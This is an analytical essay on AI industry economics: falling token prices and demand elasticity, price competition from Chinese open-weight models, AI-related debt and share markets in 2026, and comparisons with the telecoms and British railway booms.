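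Supply is growing fast enough to make a glut possible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Rising rents suggest that demand has grown even faster.

### Do lower prices bring in more money?

Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. Applied to AI income, the argument depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity ε is constant, use Q and income R depend on the price p as follows:

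Q = A × p^(−ε) and R = A × p^(1−ε)

Here A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the models are. If the price halves, income is multiplied by 2^(ε−1). Income falls by 29 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same at 1, and rises by 41 percent at 1.5.

The best academic estimates of the price elasticity of demand are close to 1. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell the same open-weight model at different prices, so that differences in model quality would not affect the results. They estimated elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11. Much of this response comes from customers switching between sellers, which adds nothing to the industry's total income. The elasticity for the whole market should therefore be smaller, and Demirer and colleagues doubt that lower prices raise total spending in the short run.

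The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5. It may also partly reflect OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. Businesses may need a year or more to find new uses for cheap AI, and a study of daily price changes can't measure that. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, also found an elasticity of almost exactly 1, but found that price explains only 18 percent of the variation in how much customers use a given model.

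OpenAI provided something like an experiment this summer. For 19 days it offered half-price access to two models through OpenRouter, and for most of that time its general price cuts applied as well. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* gives the results:

| Model | Combined discount for most of the period | Use | Approximate spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90 percent | 13.8 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
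| Terra | 60 percent | 5.6 times as high | 2.2 times as high |

Spending on both models rose, which implies elasticities above 1. But about three-quarters of the market share they gained came from other developers. Use of most competing models also rose slightly, so some of the extra use was new to OpenRouter, although customers may have moved it from OpenAI's own service to get the discount. Both models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discount began, so their use might have grown anyway. Although the experiment is strong evidence that a developer can win customers by cutting its prices, it only weakly supports the idea that the whole industry earns more when every developer does so.

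Use is growing, but lower prices are only part of the cause. In May, Vercel's customers used 20 percent more tokens even though the average price rose almost 20 percent. In July, they used 59 percent more and spent 37 percent more, according to *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Charles, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, also found paid use rising as prices fell, but it acknowledges in *Jevons or Bust* that it is hard to tell whether price was the reason.

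Better models are probably the larger cause, because they raise A in the formula. If the elasticity were only 0.8, halving the price would reduce income by 13 percent. But if better models also made customers want 50 percent more AI at any given price, income would instead rise by about 31 percent. The income behind the debt therefore depends more on models continuing to improve than on the Jevons paradox. If progress stalled while competitors kept cutting prices, income could fall quickly.

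Demand showed some signs of weakening in late summer. Fortune cites data from Ramp, whose software tracks corporate spending. The top 1 percent of spenders, which supply about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. The share of use going to the most advanced models fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. But these declines cover only about a month, and Anthropic's revenue still grew 47 percent in the quarter that included August.

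### Lower costs or thinner margins?

A price cut does little harm if the seller's costs fall by as much. Suppose a developer earns $100 and spends $40 on serving its customers, which leaves a gross profit of $60. If it halves its prices, the result depends on both the elasticity and the cost of each token:

| Elasticity | Income | Gross profit if the cost per token also halves | Gross profit if the cost stays the same |
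|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $71 | $42 | $14 |
| 1 | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| 1.5 | $141 | $85 | $28 |

If costs don't fall, gross profit drops by more than half even at an elasticity of 1.5. A price war could therefore raise an AI developer's revenue but leave it less money for research and long-term computing contracts.

Both leading developers say they are passing on savings. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says the company's engineers and models cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 percent and made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If these gains do not overlap, they reduce the cost per token by about 30 percent. Similar savings on the other GPT-5.6 models would easily cover the 20 percent price cut to Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, but not the 80 percent price cut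 to Luna. Either Luna had a large profit margin before, or OpenAI had other savings, or it gave up profit to keep customers. Woolf suspects competition was the reason, since OpenAI's chart suggests that Luna at its old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

Anthropic seems to have room for lower prices. Serving customers cost about 15 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If its prices halved and neither its costs nor its customers' use changed, that share would still be about 30 percent. But research also requires computing, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or almost 60 percent of revenue. Most of the September price cuts came too late to affect that quarter, so the fourth quarter will be a better test of their effect.

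OpenAI's revenue has been flat since it cut its prices in September, as it would be if the price elasticity of demand were about 1. But OpenAI may also have lost customers to Anthropic, and much of its income comes from subscriptions.

A company can lower the effective price of its models without changing its subscription fees. In July OpenAI kept its subscription prices and usage allowances the same but counted Luna and Terra at lower rates, so subscribers could use more for the same money. Suppose someone pays $20 a month and costs OpenAI $10 to serve. If that person doubles their use, the cost stays at $10 if the cost per token has halved, but rises to $14 if it has fallen by only 30 percent. OpenAI also bears the cost of serving free users, who can use Terra in two of its products.

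Some sellers are probably losing money on each token. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers and that private credit pays for the difference. An unnamed industry insider told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). A seller charging so little would have almost nothing left to pay for its chips. If lenders stopped funding the weakest sellers, token prices might recover, but those lenders would already have lost money.

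Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Nolan that the price war is reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI. He thinks optimistic investors wrongly assume that better models will always cost more. The $50 flagships are some evidence for that assumption, but Woolf finds that GPT-6.1 Sol performs about as well as OpenAI's flagship at a fifth of the price.

### Competition from Chinese open-weight models

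The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so any company with enough GPUs can sell access to it. More than 20 companies sell access to some of these models, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Many customers still preferred the closed ones, and the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 45 percent in August 2025 to 25 percent in December.

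Chinese developers have since made open-weight models more popular. In July 2026, CNBC found that Chinese models had reached 46 percent of the tokens American businesses used on OpenRouter, according to Forkast. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes customers from Silicon Valley to Europe switching to save money.

Token counts overstate how much income the closed developers have lost. In July, open-weight models handled 36 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for only 8.6 percent of the spending, though that was up from just under 4 percent in June. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to charge their remaining customers less to keep them from switching to the cheaper models.

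Chinese models are not always the cheapest. OpenAI's Terra cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens after a price cut in July. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, cost $3 and $15, according to IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), which considers Terra the stronger model. Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November, so other companies can now undercut Moonshot's price. Global Times reports that some Chinese developers raised their prices earlier in the year before cutting them in May and June.

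Open-weight models threaten AI developers more directly than chip owners, because running these models also requires chips. SemiAnalysis names them as one cause of the rush to rent GPUs this spring. But chip owners also depend on developers' research spending. In early 2026, Anthropic spent about $55 of every $100 it earned on computing, most of it for research. If a customer switches to an open-weight model and pays $10 instead of $100 for the same work, at most $10 can go toward chips. Chip owners would need many more such customers to replace the lost research spending.

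### Who gains from cheaper AI

Customers gain most clearly from falling model prices. Developers that cut their costs faster than their prices also gain, as do hyperscalers that use AI in their own products. Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of running AI in Google's search engine or Meta's advertising system, whose income doesn't depend on token prices.

Owners of the newest chips can gain as well, while those with older chips lose. Suppose an old chip produces 10 million tokens an hour and a new one produces 25 million. At 40 cents per million tokens, they earn $4 and $10 an hour. If the price halves, they earn $2 and $5. At an elasticity of 1.5, the industry's total income would rise by 41 percent, but an old chip that was already busy all the time couldn't produce more tokens, so its income would still halve. The industry's extra income would go to whoever adds new chips.

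Better software can increase the income from older chips. If it doubled the old chip's output, the owner would earn $4 an hour again. A shortage also helps, because customers who can't get the newest chips will pay more for older ones. Tunguz reports that in six weeks this spring, the B200's rent rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour, and its premium over the previous generation, the H200, grew from $0.28 to $1.80. These figures imply that the H200's rent also rose, from about $2.03 to $3.15 an hour, even as the gap between the two chips widened.

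Lenders to owners of older chips therefore depend on the shortage lasting, or on software improving as fast as token prices fall. CoreWeave's August loan lasts longer than the average contract behind it. Even if cheaper AI greatly increases the industry's total income by 2029, CoreWeave could still be unable to rent out its chips for enough to finish repaying that loan.

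## What do share and bond prices show so far?

Investors became more cautious about AI in the second half of 2026, but they kept investing in it. Between June and mid-November, companies that supply the data-centre boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value, and by mid-October one CoreWeave bond yielded more than 15 percent a year. Yet Anthropic raised $119.5 billion from its 19 November share offering and an accompanying private placement.

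### What each price can reveal

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so a small change in their expectations can move it a lot. In the earlier example, a share worth $500 at 6 percent growth was worth $333 at 5 percent. A share price can therefore fall by a third without anyone expecting a default. Investors may have become slightly less hopeful, or higher interest rates may have led them to want a higher return.

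The credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on safe government debt, is a more direct guide to default. If lenders expect to recover a fraction w of their money after a default, the yearly chance of default h that would justify a spread s is roughly

h = s / (1 − w)

Suppose government bonds yield 5 percent, a CoreWeave bond yields 15 percent and lenders expect to recover 40 percent if it defaults. The spread is 10 percentage points, so the implied default rate, h, is about 17 percent a year, and the chance of a default within five years is about 60 percent. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) relays a similar figure from the *New York Times*, which reported in October that bond investors were pricing in a more than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations.

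Such figures usually overstate the chance of default, because lenders also want compensation for uncertainty and for holding a bond that may be hard to sell. If that compensation made up half of the 10 points, the five-year chance of default would be about 35 percent.

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default. At a price of 1% a year, insuring $10 million of debt costs $100,000 annually. The price rises when investors think default is more likely, but it can also rise when a bank that has lent too much to one company for its own comfort buys swaps to reduce its exposure.

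The volume of new debt is harder to interpret, since it falls both when lenders pull back and when borrowers need less money. Spreads help to separate the two, because they should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

None of these measures gives the chance of a crash, in which many companies fail together. Suppose two borrowers each have a 10 percent chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance that both default is 1 percent. If both borrowers depend entirely on the same customer, that chance is 10 percent. The spread on each borrower's debt could be the same in both cases.

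### Suppliers' shares fell furthest

The slump in AI shares began in late June. Amazon and Alphabet fell about 5 percent on 22 June, and chip makers led the market down the next day (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*). Earlier in June, Alphabet had said it would sell $80 billion of shares to help pay for its investments. By 19 July, South Korea's main share index was in a bear market, which usually means a fall of at least 20 percent from its peak. Two chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had recently made up almost half of that index (Axios, 2026, *Investors blink on the AI trade*).

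The index company MSCI thinks these falls had little to do with AI's prospects and happened because too many investors held the same shares and sold them together. According to its *A Crowded Trade Unwinds, but the AI Growth Story Does Not*, AI hardware shares gained about 106 percent between the start of 2026 and 22 June, then lost around 20 percent in five weeks, which would still leave them up about 65 percent. The biggest winners fell the most, which fits MSCI's explanation. But these companies also depend most on data-centre construction, so the pattern would look similar if investors had begun to doubt the building plans.

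The $4.2 trillion loss is a *Financial Times* figure for a group of manufacturers, utilities and miners. It erased almost half of the $9.4 trillion in value they had gained over the previous twelve months. EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026) reports that Comfort Systems, which installs cooling equipment, and Corning, which makes fibre-optic products, had each fallen by about half from their peaks. It links the losses to fears of slower construction and local limits on data centres, but also to tighter monetary policy, which tends to lower the value of all shares.

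The sell-off of Thursday 5 November shows the same split between suppliers and their customers. Dziurko (2026), in *$2.5T has been wiped from US stocks*, a personal newsletter, lists the day's losses:

| Company | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2.3 percent |
| Microsoft | 3.3 percent |
| Amazon | 3.6 percent |
| Nvidia | 7.5 percent |
| Dell | 12.9 percent |
| Micron | 14.2 percent |
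| AMD | 14.8 percent |

Dziurko doubts that investors had suddenly lost faith in AI. If Amazon spends less on chips, it keeps more cash, while the chip makers lose sales. This reading is sensible but not very comforting, because pessimists expect a cut in investment to start a downturn. A week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, so some of the losses by mid-November may have had causes unrelated to demand for AI.

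American shares were still expensive in late October. 樊 reports that the Fed found prices had fallen over the past year relative to expected profits, because investors had come to expect higher profits. Even so, prices were above their historical median relative to profits, and the extra return investors could expect for holding shares instead of safe bonds was near the low end of its historical range.

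### Debt became harder to sell

Borrowers worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June and $23 billion in September, a fall of about 80 percent, according to a chart in Parekh's newsletter, which draws on reports by the *Financial Times*, Axios and the *New York Times*. June was unusually busy. If the count includes the $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips, that deal made up almost a third of the month's total. But September was also well below the average of about $68 billion a month implied by the Fed's count of more than $680 billion by October.

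Both borrowers and lenders contributed to this. Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large data-centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, and a delayed project needs less money for now. But lenders were also asking for better terms. In September CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to make big concessions to investors, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Late that month, investment-grade bonds backed by data centres rented to hyperscalers had spreads almost 1.8 percentage points above those on the hyperscalers' own comparable debt. Van Nieuwerburgh had put the gap for Meta's Hyperion bonds at about 1.2 points.

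CoreWeave's trouble was worst in mid-October, when its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week. The yield above 15 percent, which Parekh takes from the *Financial Times* and Axios, was on an unsecured bond, whose holders have no claim on particular chips. CoreWeave's chief executive called the price moves irrational, and the shares recovered somewhat after Huang defended the company. Lenders have been more willing to lend when they have a claim on chips and customer contracts, as with the $4.3 billion loan CoreWeave arranged in December.

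Bonds for an Oracle data centre in Michigan also fell, from an issue price of 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88 by late October. Higher interest rates explain some of this fall. The Fed found that government bond yields had risen significantly since its May report, and when new bonds pay more, old ones lose value even if the borrower is as safe as before. For example, if a 20-year bond pays 6.5 percent and investors start to demand 7.5 percent, its price falls from 100 to about 90.

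Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, avoided much of the fall. Schmedders notes that it bought about $18 billion of the Hyperion debt in 2025 and about $10 billion of the Michigan debt in April 2026, and had sold about half of each by late October. Bloomberg first reported the sales. A Chinese-language article by 杨, *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*, adds that Pimco had bought both at a discount and that the Hyperion bonds once traded above 110. A cautious investor might take such a profit without expecting a crash.

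Pimco's other decisions suggest it was being selective. It stayed out of the Broadcom deal for Anthropic, loans for an Oracle project in New Mexico, and about $11 billion of high-yield bonds from the investment company SoftBank. But it remained one of the largest holders of the Hyperion and Michigan bonds, and it contributed $4 billion to a financing for SpaceX's AI business.

On 30 October, S&P changed the outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative. Tuoi Tre News' *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026) attributes the change to uncertainty about the company's capital spending and free cash flow. S&P expects Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, and its debt to rise from about 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times in 2027. It also thinks Meta has fewer ways than its peers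 to make money from AI.

A negative outlook means that S&P may lower the rating within two years. Meta's rating is AA−, the fourth-highest grade, and a one-step cut would leave it well inside investment grade, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). The price of insurance against a Meta default reached a record in October, but for a company with so little debt, even a record price can imply a very small risk of default.

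### Who could still raise money

Anthropic's offering is the strongest evidence that investors still want to own AI companies. It sold its shares at $83 each, two weeks after the sell-off of 5 November and during a bad month for AI shares. Its suppliers, which had their own reasons to support a customer, bought $26 billion of the shares. Other investors bought $93.5 billion, about four times all the AI debt issued worldwide in September. They could read the company's accounts before buying, including its operating loss and spending commitments. Investors did not have the same confidence in every developer, since OpenAI was struggling to raise money.

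Borrowing recovered as well. In October banks and Blackstone arranged $63 billion to pay for more of Anthropic's chips, and heavy bond sales continued into November. According to Schmedders, these sales pushed down the prices of existing AI bonds. Borrowers could find buyers, but they had to offer better terms. AI shares also rallied at the end of November.

The Fed found that spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds had changed little since its previous report and that spreads on high-yield bonds had widened slightly, with both still below their long-run medians. This is good evidence that lenders had not turned against companies in general, but weaker evidence about AI. *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) puts AI-related debt at about 15 percent of the US investment-grade market. If spreads on that debt rose by 0.2 percentage points and other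 spreads did not change, the average would rise by only 0.03 points. The Fed's data also end on 28 October, before S&P's warning about Meta and the November sell-off.

The yield gap between data-centre bonds and the debt of the centres' tenants had narrowed to about 1.46 percentage points by 10 November, according to Pimco figures reported in 观点新媒体's *Pimco：数据中心建设放缓 AI债券利差或收窄* (2026). Pimco's strategist Lotfi Karoui expects it to narrow further, because permit problems and rising costs will delay projects and reduce the supply of new bonds. He predicts that construction will take longer and progress less evenly, without a real reduction in its scale.

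Pimco owns many of these bonds and would gain if Karoui were right. The gap can also narrow because lenders begin to worry about Meta. The spread on Meta's own debt then rises towards the spread on the debt of the data centres it rents, though neither debt has become safer. Still, a narrower gap five days after a severe fall in shares does not suggest that lenders were panicking.

### The Fed's survey of 23 people

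In September and October, the Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms what could threaten the financial system. Lichtenberg reports that 87 percent named AI, up from 50 percent in the survey published in May. A broad fall in the price of risky assets came second, at 52 percent. Higher long-term interest rates followed at 48 percent, then cyberattacks and government debt at 43 percent each, according to 信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*.

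The 87 percent is 20 of the 23 people surveyed. A year earlier the Fed also surveyed 23 people, ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025) reported, and WICPA's *Fed survey* puts the share naming AI at 30 percent, or 7 people. The May figure was half, which is impossible with 23 answers, so the group must have changed at least slightly.

Even a small survey can detect a change this large, but this sample is not random. Staff at the New York Fed choose whom to ask, and a few new names could change the result. The people they ask also talk to one another and read the same news. If the 23 people surveyed in the autumn were a random sample of financial professionals, the true share worried about AI would probably be between 68 and 95 percent. If the spring sample were random too, and 11 of 22 people had named AI then, chance alone would produce a change this large about once in a hundred times.

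The survey's question limits its findings even more than the sample does, because respondents named risks they considered important without giving the chance that any would occur. Somebody who thinks an AI crash has a 5 percent chance could reasonably name it. Their worries about AI also included cyberattacks, which could harm banks even if every data centre were profitable. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI has become a common worry among the Fed's contacts, but not of how many expect a crash.

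### A loss of confidence or a sorting of borrowers?

If investors had lost confidence in AI generally, strong and weak borrowers should have lost access to money together. If lenders were telling them apart, the weak should pay much more while the strong continued to borrow. The evidence from the debt market fits the second account better:

| Debt | What investors wanted | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
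| Investment-grade companies in general | Spreads little changed | To 28 October |
| Data centres rented by hyperscalers | 1.46 points more than on the tenants' own debt | 10 November |
| Broadcom-related AI bonds | Price of about 96 cents on the dollar | Late October |
| Oracle's Michigan data centre | Price of about 88 cents on the dollar | Late October |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bond | Yield above 15 percent | Mid-October |

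Lenders were already distinguishing between borrowers before the summer. By mid-May the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had risen sharply, while stronger companies were making record bond sales without a dramatic rise in spreads. Eufinger and Sakasai note that Oracle's expected capital spending for 2026 was about twice the cash from its operations.

Investors have also been hard on companies whose plans far exceed what they have built. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion to deliver the computing capacity it has promised, mostly to OpenAI, but has not yet completed a data centre. Parekh reports that its share offering is on hold. Even an investor who expects AI to succeed has good reason to refuse the company money, given these problems.

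Meta can easily pay its debts, yet insuring them has become more expensive, so investors sorting strong borrowers from weak ones does not explain everything. Eufinger and Sakasai found that even Alphabet and Meta were paying extra because they were selling so many bonds. An investor who trusts Meta completely may still want a higher return before putting a tenth of a fund into its bonds. This raises costs for strong and weak borrowers alike, and it will continue for as long as the companies need to borrow so much.

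Lenders also need to know what each borrower owes to tell sound companies from weak ones. Fed Governor Michael Barr warned in November that complicated financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because investors cannot easily see who bears the risk. They may then sell the bonds of sound companies along with those of weak ones.

Share investors marked down chip makers, cooling firms and cable makers together, including companies with little debt, which suggests that they expect data-centre construction to grow more slowly than they did in June. Lenders are contributing to that slowdown by refusing money to the weakest builders. Up to early December this looks like a correction in expectations about construction. A general loss of confidence in AI would be hard to reconcile with the success of Anthropic's offering.

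## What happened after earlier infrastructure booms?

Most technology booms that needed a lot of construction have ended badly for investors. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) draws on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies. About 200 of them had a building boom, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

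Those odds are poor, but a fall in share prices need not lead to many defaults or a recession. The 200 booms also vary widely, from British bicycles in the 1890s to American nuclear power in the 1970s. The telecoms boom that crashed after 2000 and the British railway boom that crashed in the 1840s are closer to the AI boom, because investors in both paid for huge networks before there were enough customers to fill them.

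### How large is the AI boom?

Van Nieuwerburgh compares booms by their average yearly investment as a share of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. The last column below adds up the yearly shares over each period.

| Boom | Period | Average share of GDP a year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4 percent | About 62 percent |
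| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 percent | About 23 percent |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 percent | About 29 percent |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8 percent | About 6 percent |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8 percent | About 22 percent |

The AI boom would be the fastest of the five, but its total investment would only be about as large as electrification's and a third of the railways'. Because the spending would take place over just eight years, customers would have much less time to find uses for what is built. About two-thirds of the money would go on computing equipment that wears out quickly. The buildings and power supply alone would come to about 0.9 percent of GDP a year, close to the figure for telecoms.

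The 2.8 percent is a projection from companies' plans. Van Nieuwerburgh starts with announced and planned projects that could add up to 200 gigawatts of American data centres, four times the 50 gigawatts already installed. At $8.2 billion per 200 megawatts, they would cost $8.2 trillion. He spreads this over eight years and assumes GDP grows by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. If companies built only half of the planned capacity, spending would average 1.4 percent of GDP a year, less than for the interstate highways. Only 36 gigawatts were under construction when he wrote in March.

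A boom looks much larger when measured by its peak year than by its average. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* reports that British railway investment reached 7 percent of GDP at its height in the 1840s. But investors put in about £180 million over the ten years to 1853, when GDP was roughly £460 million to £600 million, so the average was only 3 to 4 percent a year. Comparing one boom's peak year with another's average can therefore make the first look twice as large. Long averages can also hide crashes, as with the American railway figure of 2.4 percent, which is averaged over a period that includes the panic of 1873. That panic followed a boom in railway lending in Europe and America, according to Edwards's (2026) review of a new history of that year.

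### The telecoms crash

The telecoms boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation opened the industry to new companies. According to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), demand forecasts became highly uncertain and proved highly inaccurate.

The most famous forecast was that internet traffic would keep doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed from the available records that traffic was doubling about once a year. If it had doubled every three months, it would have grown 16-fold each year, or about 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Each of the world's internet users would then have needed about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, while most had modems that could send no more than 28,000 bits a second.

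The forecast had some basis, because traffic did grow that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which it attributed to UUNET, WorldCom's internet business. In a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim, and in another post he explained that UUNET's executives had mostly meant the capacity of their own network, which is a measure of supply. Yet in late 2000 the head of Level 3, a fibre company, still cited the rapid doubling of traffic as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand.

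Odlyzko had detailed records for one link between Swiss universities and the United States. From May 1996 to February 2001, its traffic rose about 20-fold (88 percent a year), while its capacity rose about 100-fold (165 percent a year). Users got faster service but did not quickly use all the new capacity. When the network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic growth picked up only briefly. This suggests that cheap computing power may not create its own demand within a year or two.

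Telecom carriers such as WorldCom, Global Crossing and Qwest borrowed heavily to build their networks. Noam (2006) puts the industry's debt at more than $1 trillion worldwide. Rivals often built duplicate networks side by side. Gerena describes companies in Washington, D.C., digging up the same streets within weeks of each other, until the mayor temporarily banned new trenches.

Equipment makers lent their customers money to buy equipment, a practice known as vendor finance. In March 2000 Lucent had $7.2 billion of such commitments, about 19 percent of its sales in the 1999 financial year, according to the magazine CFO. Nortel had $4.1 billion at the end of 2000. The practice was partly rational, according to one view in Euromoney's *vendor finance the accidental credit investors*, because suppliers were competing for the next generation of orders. But if a customer failed, the supplier lost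 both the customer and the loan. Nortel extended $150 million of credit in 2000 to NETtel, which filed for bankruptcy that October. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, or about 14 cents for each dollar of Nortel's credit.

There were now too many networks for the number of customers. Carriers cut their prices to fill empty lines and then could not cover their interest (Thoelcke 2026, *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*). Nortel said in 2001 that capital markets had also "significantly reduced the flow of funds" to its customers, who responded by cutting their orders (Internet News, *Nortel 2Q Loss Expected to Reach $1.5 Billion*). By Noam's account, the industry's capital spending eventually fell by half.

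Even suppliers that survived lost most of their market value. Between January 2000 and December 2002, Cisco's shares fell by 76 percent and Corning's by 92 percent. In the current boom, Corning's shares have halved since their peak.

Global Crossing, which had 165,000 kilometres of fibre in 27 countries, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. Investors had valued it at $50 billion two years earlier, according to the Australian research site Caslon. WorldCom's failure that summer was larger, with about $30 billion owed to bondholders and about $3 billion to banks, according to GlobalCapital's *Worldcom Bondholders Gear Up For Recovery Battle*.

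WorldCom had committed accounting fraud, but Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, think it failed because it lost its credibility and could no longer refinance its debt. Its bonds lost their investment-grade rating in May 2002, and it defaulted within two months. Bondholders recovered $12 to $14 of every $100 they were owed. Even investors who had bought the bonds a few months earlier, at $40 for every $100 of face value, lost about two-thirds of their money.

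Telecoms and other communications companies accounted for 52 percent of the $96.9 billion of American high-yield bonds that defaulted in 2002. Their creditors recovered an average of 16.6 percent, so they lost roughly $42 billion on that year's defaults. In Europe, 40 percent of all high-yield debt defaulted in the same year, nearly all of it telecoms debt.

The cables remained, and some companies kept their networks while shedding much of their debt in bankruptcy. Euromoney's *How the big ones got away* reports that by mid-2003 the cable operator NTL had already returned to business, and WorldCom and Global Crossing were preparing to follow. It adds that smaller companies that had avoided bankruptcy now had to compete with these rivals for lenders' attention. Verizon later bought WorldCom's successor, and Level 3 bought Global Crossing. Their cables went on to carry streaming video and cloud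 services, but this brought no money to the people who had financed the cables in 1999.

### Britain's Railway Mania

British railway investors had a similar experience in the 1840s, although they mainly bought shares instead of debt. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, explains that individuals supplied almost all the money, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. They hoped for dividends of 10 percent a year when government bonds paid about 3 percent. But the railways cost more to build and run than they expected, and fewer people used them. Dividends averaged about 2.8 percent a year from 1849 to 1858.

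Railway share prices peaked in mid-1845 and then fell for about four years, but construction kept growing until 1847. An investor in a typical £20 share paid perhaps £1 at the start and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. Railways could therefore keep collecting money for their projects after their share prices had fallen. The AI companies' $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees could have a similar effect, because a fall in share prices would not cancel them.

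Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line, but companies had built only about 4,000 by the early 1850s. Many enthusiasts correctly predicted that Britain would have a network of about 20,000 miles, but it did not reach that size until around 1920, and they lost their money.

An earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, ended well. Share prices also collapsed after the first excitement, but investment continued and the lines became profitable. People who invested in the mid-1830s earned more than they would have on government bonds. Their success helped persuade investors to put far too much into railways a decade later.

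### Why the losses of 2008 did more damage

The fall in the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US stock index, wiped out $4.4 trillion after 2000, according to *Bubbles and Crashes*. The recession that followed was much milder than the one after the housing crash, when unemployment reached 10 percent. An important reason the later recession was worse is that banks had borrowed to buy mortgages and mortgage-backed securities.

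Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, financed with $95 of borrowing and $5 of its shareholders' money. A loss of $5 makes it insolvent. A loss of $2 leaves it with $3 of its own money, and to get back to $20 of assets for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $38 of them. If many banks sell at once, prices fall and cause further losses. The banks also lend less to businesses that have nothing to do with housing. Someone who bought $100 of technology shares with savings and lost half is poorer, but does not have to sell anything to repay a lender.

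Telecoms losses mostly fell on investors of this second kind. WorldCom owed bondholders ten times as much as it owed banks. Altman and Bana call the high-yield market's decline in 2002 "orderly with little panic", even though it was a record year for defaults. (Banks' borrowing does not explain the whole difference between the two recessions, because American homeowners were also deeply in debt and had to cut their spending.)

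Much of the AI debt is also outside banks. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that private credit will supply about $800 billion, or 70 percent, of the debt needed to meet the hyperscalers' demand for computing from 2025 to 2028. Having this debt outside banks makes a repeat of 2008 less likely, as long as the lenders have not borrowed too much themselves. But the Federal Reserve has found that banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to AI.

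### How well do the comparisons fit?

The companies leading the AI boom are much richer than the telecoms carriers were, and most could pay their debts with money from their other businesses. Wang and Chen cite cloud computing as a boom in which a few large companies built expensive infrastructure and earned lasting income from it.

Thoelcke thinks Oracle and CoreWeave look more like the old carriers. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle's capital spending more than tripled to $28.5 billion, its free cash flow was −$5.4 billion and its interest bill rose by 55 percent. CoreWeave has $87 billion of liabilities and only $4 billion of equity, so a fall of less than 5 percent in its assets' value would wipe out that equity on paper.

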